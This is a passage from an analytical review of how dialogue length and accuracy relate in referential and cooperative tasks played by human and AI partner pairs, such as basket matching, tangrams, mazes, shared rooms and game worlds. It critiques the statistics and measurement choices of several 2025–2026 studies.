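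*MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of turns directly. Two copies of a model had to combine private information, for example to work out which of two chess positions came earlier in a game. Each player could send up to 128 tokens in total, over a maximum of two, four, eight or 16 turns. In most games the extra turns didn't help. When one player had to pick out the picture that the other described, every model did worse with more turns, even though the players could have spread the same messages over them.

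In the picture games, the models made more mistakes when the turn limit was higher because they stopped too early, not because they talked for too long. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average when it could have used 16, and it guessed before it had enough information. Because each turn allowed so few tokens, stopping early meant that the partners said less in total.

An experiment could test whether pairs in PARLEY struggle because of the earlier conversation or because the puzzle is difficult. At turn 20, the experimenters could give the puzzle, in its current state, to two new copies of GPT-4o that haven't seen the conversation. If the new pair succeeded more often than the old one in the same number of turns, the earlier conversation would have been hurting the old pair's chances.

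## Matching pictures and objects with human and AI partners

The Stony Brook pairs had completed the basket task without an error. Zeng and colleagues gave a harder version to people and to GPT-5.2, a vision-language model from OpenAI. Accuracy and dialogue length both changed from round to round, sometimes in opposite directions.

The director saw pictures of 12 baskets in a set order and described them in a text chat. The matcher had the same 12 pictures mixed with six others and had to put the director's 12 in the same order. Each pair did this four times with the baskets reshuffled, keeping the same roles and seeing its score after each round. The partners could exchange as many messages as they liked. People knew that their partner might be an AI, but not whether it was. The 89 pairs covered all four combinations of human and AI directors and matchers.

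| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change per round | Words in round 1 | Change per round | Change in turns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 32 | 80% | +4.0 points | About 450 | −75 | −4.1 |
| AI and AI | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | 1,355 | +11 | −0.3 |
| AI and human | 17 | 85% | −15.3 points | About 900 | −25 | +0.2 |
| Human and AI | 22 | Below 80% | −1.1 points | Above 1,355 | −129 | −5.7 |

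Each change per round is the slope of a straight line fitted to the results for the four rounds. The rounded word counts are estimates based on Zeng and colleagues' report that, in round 1, AI pairs used about three times as many words as human pairs, and AI directors with human matchers used about twice as many. All three changes are statistically significant for human pairs. Only the fall in accuracy is significant for both kinds of pair with an AI director, and only the fall in turns is significant for human directors with AI matchers.

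Zeng and colleagues contradict themselves about which pairs used the most words. They report in their results section that human directors with AI matchers used many more words and turns than other pairs in every round, but they conclude that pairs with AI directors produced many more words. The results section is more likely to be right about the individual pairings. It describes the fall in effort for human directors with AI matchers as slight, although these pairs used nearly 400 fewer words in the last round than in the first. A drop that large is slight only if they started with well over a thousand words. The conclusion could still hold if all pairs with human directors are pooled, since the all-human pairs used the fewest words and were the most numerous.

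### Round 1 and round 4

In round 1, the AI pairs ranked first on accuracy and the human pairs third, but the two swapped places when ranked by fewest words. The human pairs and the AI directors with human matchers took about the same number of turns. The AI pairs placed about one and a half more baskets correctly than the human pairs but used about 900 more words, or roughly 600 words for each extra basket.

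By round 4 the human pairs were better on both measures. They were more than 90% accurate and used about half as many words as they had at the start, while the AI pairs' accuracy had fallen to 77% and they still used 1,384 words. An evaluator who stopped after one round could have recommended the AI pairs for any task where accuracy mattered most.

Dialogue length was most misleading when AI directors worked with human matchers. Accuracy fell from 85% to about 40%, while the number of turns stayed flat and the word count fell slightly. These teams would have seemed steady or even improving if judged by length alone.

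The human pairs fell from about 47 words per correctly placed basket in round 1 to 21 in round 4. The AI pairs rose from 122 to 151, and the AI directors with human matchers rose from about 90 to 180.

Some errors had little to do with misunderstanding. After round 1, AI directors occasionally described the baskets in the wrong order, so a matcher could understand a description, pick the right picture and still put it in the wrong position. In one AI pair's third round, the matcher chose correctly despite a wrong description. The director's last description was of a dark oval basket with a pale band, but the matcher chose the target, a picnic basket. Only seven pictures remained by then, so the matcher may have made a lucky guess.

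### Who did the work

Human directors usually described items in short instalments, and human matchers answered "done" or "got it". AI directors wrote long descriptions, which AI matchers repeated almost in full before asking for confirmation. One human pair had settled on "scary rodent" for a rabbit-shaped basket by round 3. In round 4, an AI pair was still describing the lid, strap and shape of a picnic basket in as much detail as in round 1.

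When a person directed an AI matcher, the matcher's checking made up much of the dialogue. In one example, the director described basket 6 as "the other rabbit basket looking into the camera". The matcher placed it, then asked whether it had two little feet and a pink nose. The director said yes, and the matcher confirmed the placement with another description. In total, the person wrote 12 words and the AI 45. In round 4, the same director mentioned the feet without being asked, and the person wrote 8 words and the AI 13.

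The averages also suggest that checking made the dialogues longer. With an AI matcher, human directors used only about 100 more descriptive words per round than with a human matcher, but the whole dialogue was at least 900 words longer. The count of descriptive words excludes words such as "the" and "with", but those can't account for a gap that large. The AI probably wrote most of the extra words, though the director still had to read them and answer its questions.

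With an AI director, the human matcher had to extract the missing information. One matcher couldn't tell two bucket-shaped baskets apart.

| Round | Turns about the basket | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | The matcher explained how the two baskets differed and asked for more detail | Correct |
| 2 | 10 | The matcher asked four questions, mostly about the band under the rim | Correct |
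| 3 | 2 | The director described a basket shaped like a cat's head, and the matcher replied "done" | Wrong |
| 4 | 3 | The director described a basket that the matcher had already placed, and accepted the matcher's objection without correcting itself | Wrong |

The two shortest exchanges were the two that failed. The matcher in round 3 could not have known that the description was of the wrong basket, so more questions might not have helped. But Zeng and colleagues observed that some human matchers asked questions at first, seemed to realise that their partner communicated badly, and gave up. Giving up shortens the dialogue and removes a chance to catch mistakes.

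Afterwards, people rated their partners on a scale of 1 to 5. For capability, directors gave human partners an average of 4.69, and matchers gave them 4.81. Human directors gave their AI matchers 2.59, and human matchers gave their AI directors 2.76. These last two ratings were almost the same, although working with AI matchers had led to very long dialogues and working with AI directors had led to a growing number of errors. The two groups differed a little more on whether the collaboration improved over time. Human matchers with AI directors gave the lowest average, 2.12, and human directors with AI matchers gave 2.77. Most people also recognised the AI as an AI, which may have lowered their ratings regardless of how it performed.

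### Why the AI pairs became less accurate

Zeng and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 without its optional reasoning step so that it would answer quickly. They then tried other settings and pairs of different models, but ran only one or two sessions of each, and in a single session one basket is worth 8.3 percentage points.

| AI director and matcher | Accuracy, round 1 → round 4 | Words, round 1 → round 4 |
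|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 pair, no reasoning (18 sessions) | 92% → 77% | 1,355 → 1,384 |
| GPT-5.2 pair, low reasoning | 100% → 92% | 1,232 → 1,134 |
| GPT-5.2 pair, medium reasoning | 92% → 92% | 1,287 → 1,467 |
| GPT-5.2 pair, high reasoning | 92% → 100% | 1,981 → 1,809 |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 92% → 50% | 900 → 1,008 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | 83% → 50% | 1,139 → 1,194 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 25% → 8% | 1,690 → 1,515 |
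| Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 33% → 63% | 2,688 → 2,112 |

Accuracy in the three reasoning settings averaged 94% in both round 1 and round 4. Zeng and colleagues saw no sign of common ground in these results because accuracy did not rise steadily, but it had almost no room to rise. The decline seen without reasoning did not appear, though the samples are too small to show that reasoning prevents it.

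Among the mixed pairs, the two that included Claude used the most words and began with by far the lowest accuracy. An accuracy of 8% is about what random placement would produce with 18 pictures. This poor start could come from trouble reading the pictures or following the required format, so it is weak evidence of how well the models talk to each other.

A later experiment suggests that the original set-up caused at least part of the decline. In the January version, the models saw each round's picture once, at the start of the round, and were told that feedback from earlier rounds showed "DIFFERENT baskets", although the same 12 baskets came back in a new order. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, kept the earlier pictures, results and transcripts in front of the models and told them that the baskets recurred.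 They ran 40 sessions of five rounds with pairs of GPT-5.2 and pairs of the newer GPT-5.5, and accuracy was high in every condition. They didn't test the corrections one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered.

With instructions much like those in the January study, the dialogues were still long. The GPT-5.2 pairs averaged 1,251 words per round and the GPT-5.5 pairs 710, and these counts fell only modestly over the five rounds. The finding that AI pairs don't shorten their dialogues on their own is therefore better supported than the finding that they lose accuracy.

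Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, found that pairs of GPT-5 instances became more accurate than human pairs. The task used ten tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes, and each figure came up five times. The director sent one description, the matcher picked a figure, and both immediately saw whether the choice was right. They then swapped roles.

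| Pair | Accuracy, first → last block of ten figures | Words per description |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% → 93% | 20 → 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% → 99% | 58 → 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% → about 70% | About 30 by the end |

Every description led to exactly one choice, so all three kinds of pair would have had the same number of turns. The AI pairs learned to understand each other, but their word counts show that they did not learn to be brief. Accuracy doesn't rise in every experiment. *TRACE* (2026) describes an earlier test with five models in which human tangram pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, while the AI pairs did not develop shared names in a comparable way.

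In the mixed pairs, people wrote longer descriptions for the AI than other participants wrote for human partners. The AI also failed to learn from its human matcher which descriptions to keep. In every other combination of partners, directors stayed closer to an earlier description if it had worked than if it had failed, but AI directors with human matchers showed no significant difference.

### Few turns, many words

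Word and turn counts usually rise and fall together. Their rank correlation was 0.74 across all the basket dialogues in the January study. They can still give very different results when one kind of partner uses many more words per turn, as *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* shows by comparing GPT-5 pairs with recordings of human pairs.

The partners looked at a board of 20 tangram pieces, and the director described the highlighted one. If the matcher chose correctly, the pair gained a point and swapped roles. If the matcher chose wrongly, the pair lost two points and kept trying. Each round covered one piece, compared with 12 baskets per round in the basket task.

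| | Human pairs | AI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 42 | 45 |
| Rounds | 3,288 | 905 |
| Successful rounds | 99.79% | 95.03% |
| Average turns to success | 2.56 | 2.03 |
| Average words per successful round | 21 | 120 |
| Director's words, first time a piece came up | 29.0 | 71.7 |
| Director's words, second time | 15.3 | 69.1 |

The AI pairs took about 20% fewer turns than the human pairs but used nearly six times as many words. Human pairs began at about five turns per piece and were down to about two by the middle of the session, while AI pairs took about two throughout. An evaluator who saw only the early turn counts would have concluded that the AI pairs communicated much better, even though the later counts were about equal.

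The AI pairs used close to the minimum number of turns. Each successful round needed a description and a reply, so 860 successful rounds required at least 1,720 turns, and the AI pairs took 1,742. The 22 extra turns allow at most 11 further exchanges across all those rounds, either to ask questions or to recover from wrong choices. The directors put so much information into the first message that the matchers almost never needed a second one.

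Human matchers could click on a piece without speaking, so a human round could succeed in one turn. Nearly a third of the human rounds contain no turn from the matcher. Counting each silent choice as a turn would add about 0.3 turns to the human average and make the AI pairs look slightly better still.

A similar minimum applied in the basket study. The AI directors had instructions to describe one basket per message and wait for a reply, which takes 24 turns for 12 baskets. The AI pairs averaged between 28 and 30 turns per round, so they could have saved at most about six. Their flat turn counts are therefore weak evidence that they failed to build on earlier rounds. Their word counts had no such minimum and also stayed flat.

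Word counts are also hard to compare in the tangram task, because the people spoke while the agents typed, and the AI matchers had instructions to explain every choice. Counting only the director's words is fairer because it leaves out those explanations, and it shows the same contrast. By the second time a piece came up, human directors had cut their descriptions by 47% and AI directors by 4%.

Among the human pairs in the basket study, round duration correlated more strongly with the number of words (rank correlation 0.79) than with the number of turns (0.57). Across all pairs, it correlated more strongly with turns (0.74) than with words (0.51), probably because a model writes much faster than a person types, so its extra words add little time until someone has to read them.

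The 95.03% success rate also needs careful interpretation. The pieces carried two-letter labels so that the AI matcher could name its choice, and directors were not allowed to reveal them. Each of the 45 AI sessions ended when a director revealed one, and the AI pairs had exactly 45 unsuccessful rounds, so every failure was apparently a revealed label in the last round of a session. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* reports that AI failures became more likely in later rounds, and interprets this as a failure to use the pair's shared history. But if each session ended at its first failure, that failure had to be in the last round, whether or not the pair used its shared history.

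The unsuccessful AI rounds averaged 6.6 turns, more than three times the average for successful ones. Many of the directors probably revealed the label only after the pair had got stuck. If so, those rounds do reflect a breakdown in communication, but revealing the label is a different kind of error from choosing the wrong piece. The success rate also does not count wrong choices that the pair later corrected.

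Two copies of GPT-5 describe a shape in much the same way whether or not they have discussed it before, so their shared wording doesn't show that they have agreed on a name. Psychologists call such an agreement a conceptual pact, a temporary understanding between particular partners about how to refer to something. To test for these pacts, the researchers created artificial pairs by combining rounds from partners who had never talked to each other but had described the same piece at a similar stage. Human partners were much more likely to share wording if they had really talked. For the AI agents, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both the real and the artificial pairs.

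### Telling models to be brief

Models can write short descriptions when explicitly told to. Hua and Artzi's *Talk Less, Interact Better* tested five earlier models as directors in a game with four photographs. With the basic instructions, the models did not shorten their messages as people did. Asking them to give no more information than necessary wasn't enough either. Telling them to make their messages "shorter and shorter every trial" worked better, but could produce labels that kept changing. GPT-4 called the same photograph "bridge construction", then "overpass work", then "concrete mixer". A human director began with "dirty truck going towards the bridge" and settled on "dirty truck".

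In the June basket experiment, Zeng, Paige and colleagues compared asking directors to be "concise but informative" with giving them much blunter instructions to use one or two words in later rounds. The blunter instructions also included a claim that the partner had to wait half a second for every character, which would make a 60-word description take about three minutes to arrive.

| Model and instructions | Average words per round | Accuracy in round 5 |
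|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, general request | 1,251 | High |
| GPT-5.2, blunt instructions | About 465 | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.5, general request | 710 | High |
| GPT-5.5, blunt instructions | About 173 | 97.5% |

GPT-5.5 directors went from about five descriptive words per basket in round 1 to fewer than three in round 5, and eventually repeated the previous round's words exactly. With ten sessions per condition, accuracies of 97.5% and 92.5% correspond to three and nine misplaced baskets out of 120. Some of the errors came from labels such as "dark round basket", which fitted more than one picture. The blunt instructions also changed the format of the replies and dropped some of the requests for confirmation, so the order to be brief may not be the only reason the dialogues were shorter.

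These results come from two copies of the same model, which may tend to use the same short label for a figure. Jones and colleagues paired GPT-5 with people and told it to compare the figures to familiar things, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. The descriptions in these games were about as short as those in games between two people. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the default instructions, but still well below that of the human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions used short descriptions and were highly accurate.

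The mixed pairs matched the human word count but did not understand each other as well as human pairs did. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need compatible ways of seeing the figures. With the default instructions, only 5% of descriptions in AI pairs relied mainly on comparisons such as "the ice skater", compared with 68% in human pairs. The new instructions raised the share in mixed pairs to 53%, but a comparison helps only if the partner sees the same likeness.

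### Training models to be brief

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model to shorten its descriptions without telling it to. A director model played repeated games with a matcher model, using sets of four pictures. For each target, the director wrote four possible descriptions, and the matcher chose a picture for each one. Training then taught the director to prefer the shortest description that had worked over any that were longer or had failed.

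Suppose the four descriptions have 12, nine, six and three words, and the matcher chooses correctly only after the 12-word and six-word versions. The training favours the six-word version over the other three. Rewarding only success would favour the two correct descriptions equally, and rewarding only brevity would favour the three-word version, even though the matcher chose wrongly after it.

In games with human matchers, the director trained on both success and brevity shortened its messages about photographs by 41% during a game, while the matchers' success rose by about 15%. For tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. A director trained only on success achieved higher accuracy, but its messages were much longer and grew by 7% during the game. Training only on brevity made messages shorter but less successful.

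The human matchers could only click on a picture, so the director never had to respond to a question or a stated misunderstanding. As in Jones and colleagues' games, every attempt had one message and one choice, so improvement could show up in the matchers' response times but not in the number of turns. By the fourth time a picture came up, people responded 52% faster to the trained director's messages about photographs and 35% faster to those about tangrams. Vaduguru and colleagues measured the time from the appearance of the message to the matcher's click, so the improvement reduced the human partner's effort as well as the amount of text the model produced.

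## Shared rooms, mazes and simulated worlds: does more talk mean fewer errors?

Vaduguru and colleagues compared versions of one model, so they could attribute the shorter messages and higher success to training. Most benchmarks compare different models. A model that talks more than another may also see or plan better, so a correlation between talk and accuracy across models may have little to do with talking. The correlation within each model's own dialogues can even run in the opposite direction. Benchmarks set in rooms, mazes and game worlds offer evidence both across models and within a single model's dialogues. As with COMMA and PARLEY, the models tested are older than the leading systems of late 2026.

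### Two views of one room

*Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduced COSMIC, a benchmark in which two copies of a model see the same simulated room from different positions. One agent, the answerer, has a multiple-choice question about the room. The other, the helper, has only its own view. Each can send up to ten messages before the answerer picks an answer, and the answerer can end the exchange early.

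COSMIC has 250 questions of each of five types. In the first four, the partners must find an object that both can see, count the shelves without counting any twice, identify the object closest to a lamp, or work out the direction of an object that only the helper can see. In the fifth, the answerer has a plan of the room and must judge whether it is correct. Guessing would be right 30% of the time overall.

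Length is measured in words per conversation. Each conversation is scored only on its final answer, so its error count is always zero or one.

Pairs of university students used about 200 words per conversation and answered 95% of their questions correctly, while the models averaged 438 words and 50% correct. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, used 613 words and got 38% right.

Among the models, the correlation between word count and accuracy was slightly positive, at 0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1 (*p* = 0.26). If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still occur about a quarter of the time. Sikarwar and colleagues conclude that word count and accuracy are largely uncorrelated, but they tested only 11 models, counting versions with and without extra reasoning separately. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.79, which makes a strong tendency for wordier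 models to do worse unlikely but is compatible with no relation or a strong tendency for them to do better.

With 11 models, a correlation must exceed 0.60 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.60, a test this small would miss it about half the time. A correlation of 0.37 would have been significant with 29 models. The interval is wide but probably still too narrow, because its calculation assumes the models are independent and they come from only five families.

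Much of the difference in accuracy is also unrelated to conversation. When Sikarwar and colleagues gave one copy of Gemini 3 Flash both pictures, it answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for two copies that had to talk. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 65% alone and 53% in pairs. So roughly two-thirds of the Gemini pairs' errors and three-quarters of the Qwen pairs' errors might have happened even with perfect communication.

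The correlation is between the models' averages, so it can't show whether a given model's longer conversations are more accurate than its shorter ones. The table gives an invented example with equal numbers of easy and hard questions.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 words, 80% right | 200 words, 40% right | 150 words, 60% right |
| Model B | 300 words, 95% right | 400 words, 65% right | 350 words, 80% right |

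Model B has longer conversations than Model A and is more accurate. But each model is less accurate in its longer conversations, because hard questions take more discussion. PARLEY's finding that success fell as conversations went on came from a single model, so it doesn't conflict with a positive correlation between conversation length and accuracy across models.

### How often partners recover from a mistake

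Sikarwar and colleagues also measured repair. A judge model read each conversation alongside both pictures and the correct answer. It scored the conversation 0 if the partners never followed a wrong line of reasoning, 1 if they did but recovered, and −1 if they never recovered. The judge scored every conversation twice, and the researchers kept only those that got the same score both times. The repair rate is the number of conversations scored 1 divided by the number scored 1 or −1.

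People had a repair rate of 79.31%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 28.04%, and Qwen3-VL-32B only 7.8%.

The human rate probably comes from a small number of conversations. With 250 dialogues, a rate of 79.31% is possible only if the number that went wrong was a multiple of 29. People gave about 12 wrong answers in total, so the most likely counts are 23 repairs out of 29 or 46 out of 58. Even with the smaller sample, the true rate would probably be above 60%, more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's.

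A low repair rate can't fully explain the models' low accuracy, because the two measures overlap. The judge had the correct answer, and its instructions defined failure to recover as reaching the wrong one. A pair that detected three misunderstandings but missed a fourth would get −1, the same as a pair that detected none. A judge without the answer could measure repair separately by marking each misunderstanding and whether the partners corrected it.

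People's conversations stayed short despite their repairs. People named several objects in the first turn and fewer in each turn after that, apparently because they had settled on landmarks that both partners could see. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash brought up new objects throughout.

The researchers also read 150 of Gemini 3 Pro's failed conversations. About 46% of the errors they found were failures to match objects between the two views, such as treating two white cabinets as one. Once both partners believe they are looking at the same cabinet, they have little reason to ask about it again, so the conversation can end quickly with a wrong answer.

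### Agreeing on the wrong route through a maze

Two agents can also agree on a wrong answer after a conversation of ordinary length. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents a 6 × 6 maze drawn in text symbols. Each agent's map hid about half of the cells, but the two maps together showed the whole maze. The partners moved one step at a time and had to agree on every move. They could describe the maze however they liked.

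A third model read the transcript and extracted the route that the partners had agreed on. The pair succeeded if that route led from the start to the goal. Davidson and colleagues also calculated a progress score:

Progress = (*a* − *b*) / *a*

Here *a* is the length of the shortest route, and *b* is the distance to the goal from the last valid position. If the shortest route is eight moves and the pair walks into a wall when it is two moves from the goal, its progress is 0.75. Neither measure counts wrong moves, so a pair that wanders and then finds the goal gets the maximum score on both.

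The collaboration gap is the difference between a model's score when it solves mazes alone and its score when it works with a copy of itself. The fairest solo test gives one agent both incomplete maps, so it has the same information as the pair. Almost all 32 models did reliably worse in pairs. GPT-4.1 mini could solve mazes alone, but two copies of it succeeded only 1% of the time, with an average progress score of 0.39. Pairs of o3 succeeded 66% of the time, and pairs of GPT-5 succeeded 97% of the time.

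Some of the gap may come from differences between the tests. Solo agents planned their whole route and could then review it, while pairs had to agree on one step at a time and had no separate review.

Dialogues typically ended within 20 to 40 messages, and they rarely failed by reaching the 50-turn limit. A successful dialogue could easily take 20 to 40 messages too, since the partners need to compare their maps and each move can take two messages, as in PARLEY's map task. An evaluator looking for unusually long dialogues would therefore miss most of the failures.

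A dialogue could end before the limit only if an agent used a completion phrase, which the instructions told it to say after reaching the goal, so most failed dialogues ended with an agent announcing success. In many of these failures, the agents had probably agreed confidently on a wrong route. In others, one agent ended the dialogue without its partner's consent, as Cohere's Command A sometimes did after wrongly concluding that it had finished. A few recorded failures were scoring mistakes. GPT-5 agents labelled cells in a format such as "r1c2", which the scoring program did not recognise, so it marked correct routes as wrong.

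An exchange between two Grok 3 agents shows how a wrong agreement can start. The first agent gave each cell's row and then its column, while the second gave the column first. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so the agents had no early sign of the mismatch. But the first agent read (1,2) as the cell to the right of the start, and the second read it as the cell below. Agents with such a mismatch can accept each other's moves while picturing different routes.

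The content of the agents' dialogue was a better guide to success than its length. Judge models scored 50 dialogues from each of 53 pairings. Each agent could earn up to three points, for establishing the start and goal, sharing its map and combining it with its partner's. The pair could earn two more points for combining the maps at the outset, or one for doing so gradually. Dividing the total by eight gave a grounding score from 0 to 1.

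Across the 53 pairings, the grounding score correlated with progress at 0.69. This could be because stronger models are better at both grounding and mazes. Davidson and colleagues therefore compared individual dialogues while controlling for the strength and family of the models, the difficulty of the maze and the number of tokens used. A full grounding score was still associated with 0.30 more progress than a score of zero. Their control for model strength used three crude levels, so it may not have removed the whole effect of ability.

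Changing who spoke first gives cleaner evidence, because the two models stay the same. The pair succeeded 52% of the time when o3 opened the dialogue with GPT-4.1 mini, and 31% of the time when GPT-4.1 mini opened. o3 usually opened by setting out its map, explaining its coordinates and asking for the missing cells. When it spoke second, it partly copied GPT-4.1 mini's less careful style.

A short message can also suit one partner better than another. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote briefly and did well with a copy of itself, succeeding 74% of the time. When it opened a dialogue with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the pair succeeded only 34% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is less capable than Pro but wrote more, reached 53% with the same partner. When Flash-Lite spoke first, the two pairs had similar success rates, at 36% and 39%.

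### When a message takes the place of an action

In the maze, agents could talk and agree on a move in the same turn. In *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each agent can do only one thing per round, so an agent that sends a message can't also act. Teams of 3 to 20 agents work in an online role-playing game with a limit of 25 to 55 rounds. In one task, a lumberjack, a woodworker and a wizard have to make a magic staff. The lumberjack can cut wood, hand over logs or send a message, but only one of these per round.

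Three agents with 25 rounds have 75 actions between them, and every message uses one. A message is worth sending if it saves more than one action later, for example by stopping two agents from gathering the same material. In one of Gemini 3 Flash's tasks, an agent wasted an action asking whether the wizard had the sticks for a staff the wizard had already made.

Length here is the number of messages the whole team sends. Shu and colleagues record whether the task succeeded instead of counting wrong actions. They also calculate a collaboration score called Causal Collaboration Effectiveness, which is the share of a team's actions that contributed to success, or zero if the task failed. A judge model starts from the action that completed the task and works backwards, marking every earlier action that helped make a marked action possible. In one attempt at the staff task, 12 of the 27 actions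 contributed, for a score of 0.44. Three additional messages that contributed nothing would have lowered it to 0.40.

| Model | Messages per task | Success rate | Collaboration score, all tasks | Collaboration score, successful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.0 | 52% | 0.320 | 0.609 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.6 | 45% | 0.294 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 44.1 | 36% | 0.206 | 0.571 |
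| DeepSeek R1-70B | 7.5 | 20% | 0.125 | About 0.63 |

The last figure for DeepSeek is its overall score divided by its success rate.

A failed task scores zero even if the team nearly finished it, and Gemini failed 48% of its tasks. When it succeeded, about 61% of its actions contributed. Shu and colleagues interpret its overall score of 0.320 as showing that less than a third of its actions contributed, but that counts every action in a failed task as contributing nothing. The models' scores on successful tasks are close together, so the larger differences in their overall scores come mainly from their success rates.

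GPT-5 Mini sent the most messages of these four models and came third in success, while DeepSeek sent the fewest and came last. The researchers suggest that models do best when they communicate enough to coordinate but not so much that it crowds out action. That is plausible, but four models are too few to establish it. The correlation between messages and success is about 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.95 to 0.97. Without DeepSeek, it would be almost exactly −1. DeepSeek may also have done badly for reasons other than sending few messages. It sent its first message in round 5 on average, while the others sent theirs in round 1 or 2.

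GPT-5 Mini spent 26% of its actions chatting on the tasks it failed, which Shu and colleagues see as a sign that it talked too much to get things done. Over all tasks, though, it averaged 131.3 actions and 44.1 messages, so chat took up 34% of its actions if those include messages, or 25% of the combined total if they don't. Unless the researchers averaged the two sets of figures differently, GPT-5 Mini didn't chat noticeably more when it failed.

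Experiments that vary how the same model communicates are more informative. Gemini 3 Flash teams that could not send messages succeeded in 22.9% of tasks, compared with 52.0% for ordinary teams. When one agent could see all the messages and coordinate everyone, success rose to 60.0%, and the average number of messages fell from 11.0 to 7.9. The coordinated teams seem to have communicated better with fewer messages.

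However, the teams may not have faced the same tasks. The ordinary teams' figures cover all 100 tasks, but the 22.9% for teams banned from sending messages and the 60.0% for teams with a coordinator correspond to 8 and 21 successes out of 35. In other tests on a subset of 35 tasks, ordinary Gemini teams succeeded 19 times and sent only 4.7 messages per task. If the subset was the same, the teams with a coordinator sent more messages than ordinary teams, and their two extra successes could easily be chance. Banning messages would still have a large effect, cutting successes from 19 to 8.

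### Questions and corrections that follow trouble

Agents may also talk more because a task is going badly. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated home where agents had to find two to seven objects and put them in the right places. In parallel tasks, every agent could enter every room. In sequential tasks, each agent had to stay in its own part of the home, so agents had to hand objects to each other. By default, each agent could send one message before every action, so talking didn't use up an action, unlike in AgentWorld.

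Agents sometimes asked where their partner was or what it was holding. These coordination queries appeared in 18% of parallel cases and 49% of sequential ones. The success rate was lower in cases with a query than in those without one, by 10 percentage points for parallel cases and 16 for sequential ones.

The cases with questions involved more objects, and agents in them more often reported being stuck or unable to find something. Liu and colleagues therefore interpret the questions as a reaction to obstacles. Telling agents not to ask would leave the obstacles in place. The figures also pool all of the models, so some of the difference could come from weaker models asking more often. For both reasons, the difference doesn't establish that the questions wasted time.

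The same problem is clearer with corrections, because the researchers also counted how often agents picked up the wrong object. In parallel tasks, cases with a correction had a success rate 7 points lower than cases without one, but they also had more than twice as many wrong grabs (3.05 against 1.37). The next table compares parallel cases with the same number of wrong grabs.

| Wrong grabs | Success with a correction | Success without a correction |
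|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.9% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 69.8% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 68.2% | 61.3% |
| 4 or more | 41.5% | 34.1% |

Cases with a correction did better in three of the four rows. After adjusting for the number of wrong grabs, Liu and colleagues estimate that corrections were associated with success rates 2 points higher in parallel tasks and 12 points higher in sequential ones. The adjustment could understate the benefit, since an early correction may prevent later wrong grabs and so move a case into a row with fewer of them.

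In 1% to 1.5% of cases, an agent wrongly announced that the task was complete, no other agent corrected it, and the task failed. In one example, every agent then waited until the steps ran out, taking no further wrong actions. In a maze dialogue, a false announcement ended the conversation early instead.

Liu and colleagues also varied how much the same model could communicate. The table shows results for sequential tasks with no messages, with one message before each action, and with discussion that could continue until the agents were ready to act.

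| Model | Success rate | Failed handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.7% → 82.3% → 81.2% | 48.6% → 32.2% → 22.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 7.3% → 36.5% → 33.3% | 73.3% → 29.4% → 30.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 4.2% → 7.3% → 2.1% | None attempted → 66.2% → 60.1% |

For the two larger models, some talk was far better than none. Without messages, they often failed to meet and pass an object. Removing messages reduced their success much less in parallel tasks, where they could work separately. Gemma's success rate in these tasks, for example, fell from 83.3% to 71.9%.

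Longer discussion did not raise success for any of the three, though it used 12% to 32% more tokens per step. Gemma's share of failed handovers fell by about a third with discussion, but its success rate hardly changed. Agents can retry a failed handover if they have steps left, so a pair may make fewer of these errors without finishing more tasks.

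## How the cases differ and how to report the two measures together

The experiments count dialogue length and errors in different ways, which explains some of the disagreements between the two measures. The table compares ten of the experiments.

| Case | Length unit | Error unit | Limits | Failed attempts in the length figure | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego models, Clark and Krych | Seconds, words | Faulty models | None reported | Included | Hiding the blocks doubled the length but barely changed errors |
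| Train timetables, Danieli and Gerbino | Turns, minutes | Failed calls | Agent B gave up after repeated trouble | Included | The slower system succeeded more often |
| Solver-expert puzzles, Ossowski and colleagues | Solver's turns | Wrong actions | 10 turns, 3 mistakes | Ten turns by rule, but the published figures don't fit | Short dialogues had many mistakes, and idle solvers had few |
| Four puzzles, *PARLEY* | Both agents' turns | Errors listed by a judge model | 30 turns | Left out | Some errors were more common in successes |
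| Bomb game, Parekh and colleagues | Game time | Strikes | 3 strikes, countdown | Sorted into strikeouts and timeouts | Pausing the clock raised the share of strikeouts |
| Baskets, Zeng and colleagues | Words, turns | Misplaced baskets | None on messages | Included, except invalid sessions | With AI directors and human matchers, length held steady as accuracy collapsed |
| Tangram board, *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* | Turns, words | Failed rounds | A revealed label ends the session | Shown both ways | AI pairs used fewer turns but more words, and failed more often |
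| Shared room, Sikarwar and colleagues | Words | Wrong final answers | 10 messages each | Included | No clear relation across models |
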